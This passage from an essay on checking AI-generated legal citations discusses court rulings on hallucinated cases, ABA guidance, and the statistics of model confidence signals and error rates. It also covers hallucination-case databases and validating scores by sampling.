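Government lawyers have the same duty. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court found that an assistant US attorney had drafted a brief with a generative AI tool without checking it. The brief contained invented quotations and misstated what several cases had decided. The court publicly reprimanded him and would have gone further if he hadn't already suffered professionally.

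Courts and regulators want AI output to be checked. In *Ayinde*, the High Court quoted a 2023 report by the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, warning that language models predict text without "a concept of 'reality'" and can produce highly plausible but incorrect results. The judges held that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check it against authoritative sources, such as the official databases of legislation and judgments, before advising a client or going to court. Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026) summarises guidance from the State Bar of California, which treats AI as an "assistive tool rather than an authoritative source" and wants people to check its output against primary materials. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), one US state's court rules now require people to verify in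 their filings that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

The American Bar Association (ABA) leaves more room for judgment. Its ethics committee wrote in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) that using a tool's output without an appropriate degree of verification "could violate the duty to provide competent representation", as quoted by the software vendor Vaquill. The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. LawSites' *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024) quotes the committee's example of a lawyer using a legal tool to generate ideas. This work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on it.

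An article in the National Law Review objects that experience is a poor guide because developers keep changing the models, and notes that the committee itself calls these tools "a rapidly moving target". This is a good objection, because a lawyer's impression of last month's answers is an informal estimate of accuracy from a small sample, perhaps from an older model, and includes only the errors the lawyer noticed. The committee's example also concerns ideas, which a lawyer will research further before using. None of the three appellate decisions lets a lawyer check fewer citations in a filing because the tool did well before.

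### What a better signal could do

One could object that this argument addresses only the weakest signals, so suppose a legal team has a much better one. Of 1,000 citations, 100 are wrong, and the signal flags 60 of those along with 180 correct ones.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 180 | 60 | 240 | 25% |
| Passed | 720 | 40 | 760 | 5.3% |
| All | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

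The signal passes 80% of correct citations and 40% of wrong ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 2. That is far more than 1.10, and it cuts the error rate almost in half. But if a brief contains ten passed citations and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - \left(\frac{720}{760}\right)^{10} \approx 0.42$$

Errors in real briefs probably cluster, since a model that does poorly in an area of law will get several citations in the same brief wrong. Fewer than 42% of briefs would then contain an error, but those that did would contain more errors on average. If the ten citations in a brief were always all right or all wrong, only 5.3% of briefs would contain an error.

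Suppose a firm would replace checking with a signal if only one brief in a hundred were faulty. With ten independent citations per brief, only about one in 1,000 passed citations could be wrong. If the odds that a citation is correct start at 9 to 1, the signal would have to raise them to 999 to 1, which takes a likelihood ratio of 111. A signal that passed 80% of correct citations could then pass only 0.7% of wrong ones. It would have to catch more than 99 of every 100 errors, and the signal in the table catches 60.

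The table's signal is much more useful for deciding which citations to check first. Someone who checks 240 citations at random will find about 24 errors, but checking the 240 flagged ones will turn up 60. Finding an error takes about four checks among the flagged citations and 19 among the others.

### Weak evidence is still evidence

A likelihood ratio of 1.10 is greater than 1, so a confident answer deserves slightly more credence than an answer about which nothing else is known. But evidence matters to a decision only if it could change that decision. A lawyer who needs an error rate of one in 1,000 has to check a citation that is 90% likely to be right, and still has to check it if the model's confidence raises that probability to 90.8%.

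The lawyer also can't build up strong evidence by repeatedly asking how sure the model is. Ten independent reports, each with a ratio of 1.10, would have a combined ratio of about 2.5. But ten answers from one model about one citation aren't independent, because whatever made the model confident the first time will usually make it confident again.

Low confidence can be more informative than high confidence. If nearly all correct citations come with a stated confidence of at least 0.8, a citation with a lower number is probably wrong. But only 8 of the 90 fabrications in Alrajeh's study had a lower number, so this check would miss most of them. A professional could reasonably treat low stated confidence as a reason to look harder and give almost no weight to high stated confidence.

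### Better models, and what the case count can show

If models keep improving, checking might become unnecessary. Figures from the French researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material seem to support this. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. The quarterly totals fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of the year, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and doesn't think hallucinations in court are a major problem.

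He may be right, but the database can't show an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. If use of AI doubled while the error rate halved, the number of cases would stay the same. Charlotin notes in his description of *AI Hallucination Cases* that it doesn't track all fake citations or all use of AI in filings. A case normally gets in only if somebody noticed the false material, a judge wrote about it and Charlotin learned of the decision. Robert adds that the database's US coverage is especially strong because US court records are easier to get, so it can't be used to rank countries either.

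Even the downward trend is uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the count at 712 at the end of 2025. Adding the 1,390 cases from the four quarters of 2026 gives 2,102, which is 232 fewer than the current total. Most of those 232 are probably older decisions that Charlotin found later. If so, the counts for the latest quarters will also grow, and part of the decline may disappear.

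*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) has similar limits. Lee attributes 64% of his 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, but warns that these figures don't establish which group makes errors more often. Some of the entries are only suspected uses of AI.

Better models are more likely to be right in the first place, which helps more than a confident tone does. If 99% of citations are right, a brief with ten of them has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and at 99.9% the chance falls to about 1%. But progress hasn't been steady. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations at a higher rate than the best version of GPT-4o. People may also check less as errors become rarer. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports an experiment in which feedback on each answer and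 cash for correct ones reduced participants' deference to faulty AI but did not eliminate it. In another study, a warning that ChatGPT summarises academic sources badly made students check its summaries more, while a warning about its mathematics had no significant effect.

### Human colleagues are overconfident too

Lawyers also misremember cases with complete assurance, and courts mostly demand no more of a model than of a person. The High Court compared the duty to check AI research with a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work, and the New York Appellate Division compared it with responsibility for work from a paralegal, an intern or another attorney. The person who files the document has to check it, whoever or whatever did the research. The signer in *Mata* relied on a human colleague's confidence, and the court did not accept that as a defence.

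A supervisor who has corrected a trainee's work for a year knows how often the trainee is wrong and on what, and can ask to see the page where the trainee found a quotation. A model that answers from memory may have no such page, and when a user asks for one, it can generate a reference as easily as it generated the quotation. A model that retrieves documents and links to them is more like the trainee, because the user can open the links.

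The comparison supports trusting neither a person's certainty nor a model's when the source is available.

### The cost of checking

Checking takes time, and saving time is a main reason for using AI. A simple rule is to check a citation when the check takes less time than the chance of an error multiplied by the time an error would waste. If a check takes five minutes and 5.3% of the passed citations are wrong, checking is worthwhile whenever an error would waste more than about 95 minutes. Replacing a brief or answering a judge's order to explain it would take far longer. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the break-even point rises to 83 hours, and the case for checking everything becomes much weaker if only the signer's own losses count.

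But the signer isn't the only person harmed. The judge in *Mata* listed the opponent's wasted time and money, the court's wasted time, and the client's loss of arguments based on real precedents. In *Farris*, the defendant had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs.

Tools can make checks easier. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes free ones from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes American court records. A lookup can expose an invented case in seconds, but catching a false quotation from a real case requires searching the decision for the quoted words. Models can also help. Demir and Canbaz found that the best ones judge claims well when they have the full text of the decision. A lawyer who uses a model this way is comparing a claim with its source rather than asking the model how sure it is.

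People without lawyers have the most to lose. Maritza Braswell, a US magistrate judge, told Thomson Reuters that holding AI tools to such a high standard that nobody uses them would be a disservice to the thousands who go without representation. For someone who would otherwise have no legal help, an answer that is right 90% of the time may be a great improvement. That is a good reason to let people use AI to understand their position, but a weaker reason to let them file its citations unchecked, since an invented case can damage their claim.

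Thomson Reuters recommends that these users choose professional legal tools over public chatbots, and doing so may well reduce errors. But the company sells such tools, and one of them, CoCounsel, produced the false quotations in *Farris*.

### Scores that people have validated by sampling

Lawyers already rely on software scores to find relevant documents in large disputes. Each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of documents, and the High Court noted that AI helps to manage such exercises. The software ranks documents by relevance, and lawyers may never read the lowest-ranked ones. The objection is that if a score is good enough for this work, it should be good enough for citations.

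The scores are acceptable because lawyers can check the results by sampling. Suppose the software sets aside 100,000 documents as irrelevant, and lawyers read a random 1,500 of them and find 15 relevant ones, or 1%. They can then estimate that the software missed about 1,000 relevant documents, with a 95% interval of roughly 600 to 1,600. If they decide that is too many, they can lower the cut-off.

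This shows that people can use a score responsibly without understanding how it works. But the random sample comes from the same documents the lawyers want to judge, whereas a firm that validates a citation score on last month's questions will apply it to new ones. The consequences of a miss also differ. Both sides expect a document search to miss some documents, which stay in the pile, while a false citation that gets past the score goes to a judge in a filing that somebody has signed.

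A team also needs a much larger sample when it can tolerate only a very low error rate. If it checks 300 passed citations and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, it would have to check about 3,000 and find no errors. With the signal in the table, it would find about 16 errors in 300 passed citations.

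A large firm or a regulator could validate a confidence score for the more modest job of deciding which answers to check first. The sample has to come from the work the score will be used on, with the same model, prompt, search settings and area of law. Mixing areas of law can make a useless score look good. In Alrajeh's data, for example, a score would look good if it only ranked every GDPR answer above every Saudi one. Someone also has to grade each citation on all the conditions a legal citation must meet, not only on whether the authority exists.

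The sample needs to include enough wrong citations to estimate how many errors the score flags. If it flags 60 of 100 errors, the true rate is probably between 50% and 69%. If it flags 6 of 10, the rate could be from 31% to 83%. A team should look separately at the errors with the best scores, since it would check those last, when time is running out.

The results no longer apply once the developer changes the model, so the team has to keep checking random citations from the bottom of the list. A firm that checks every citation before filing already does this work and only has to record the results. If it starts checking only the flagged citations, it will miss errors in the rest, and its record will make the score look more reliable than it is.
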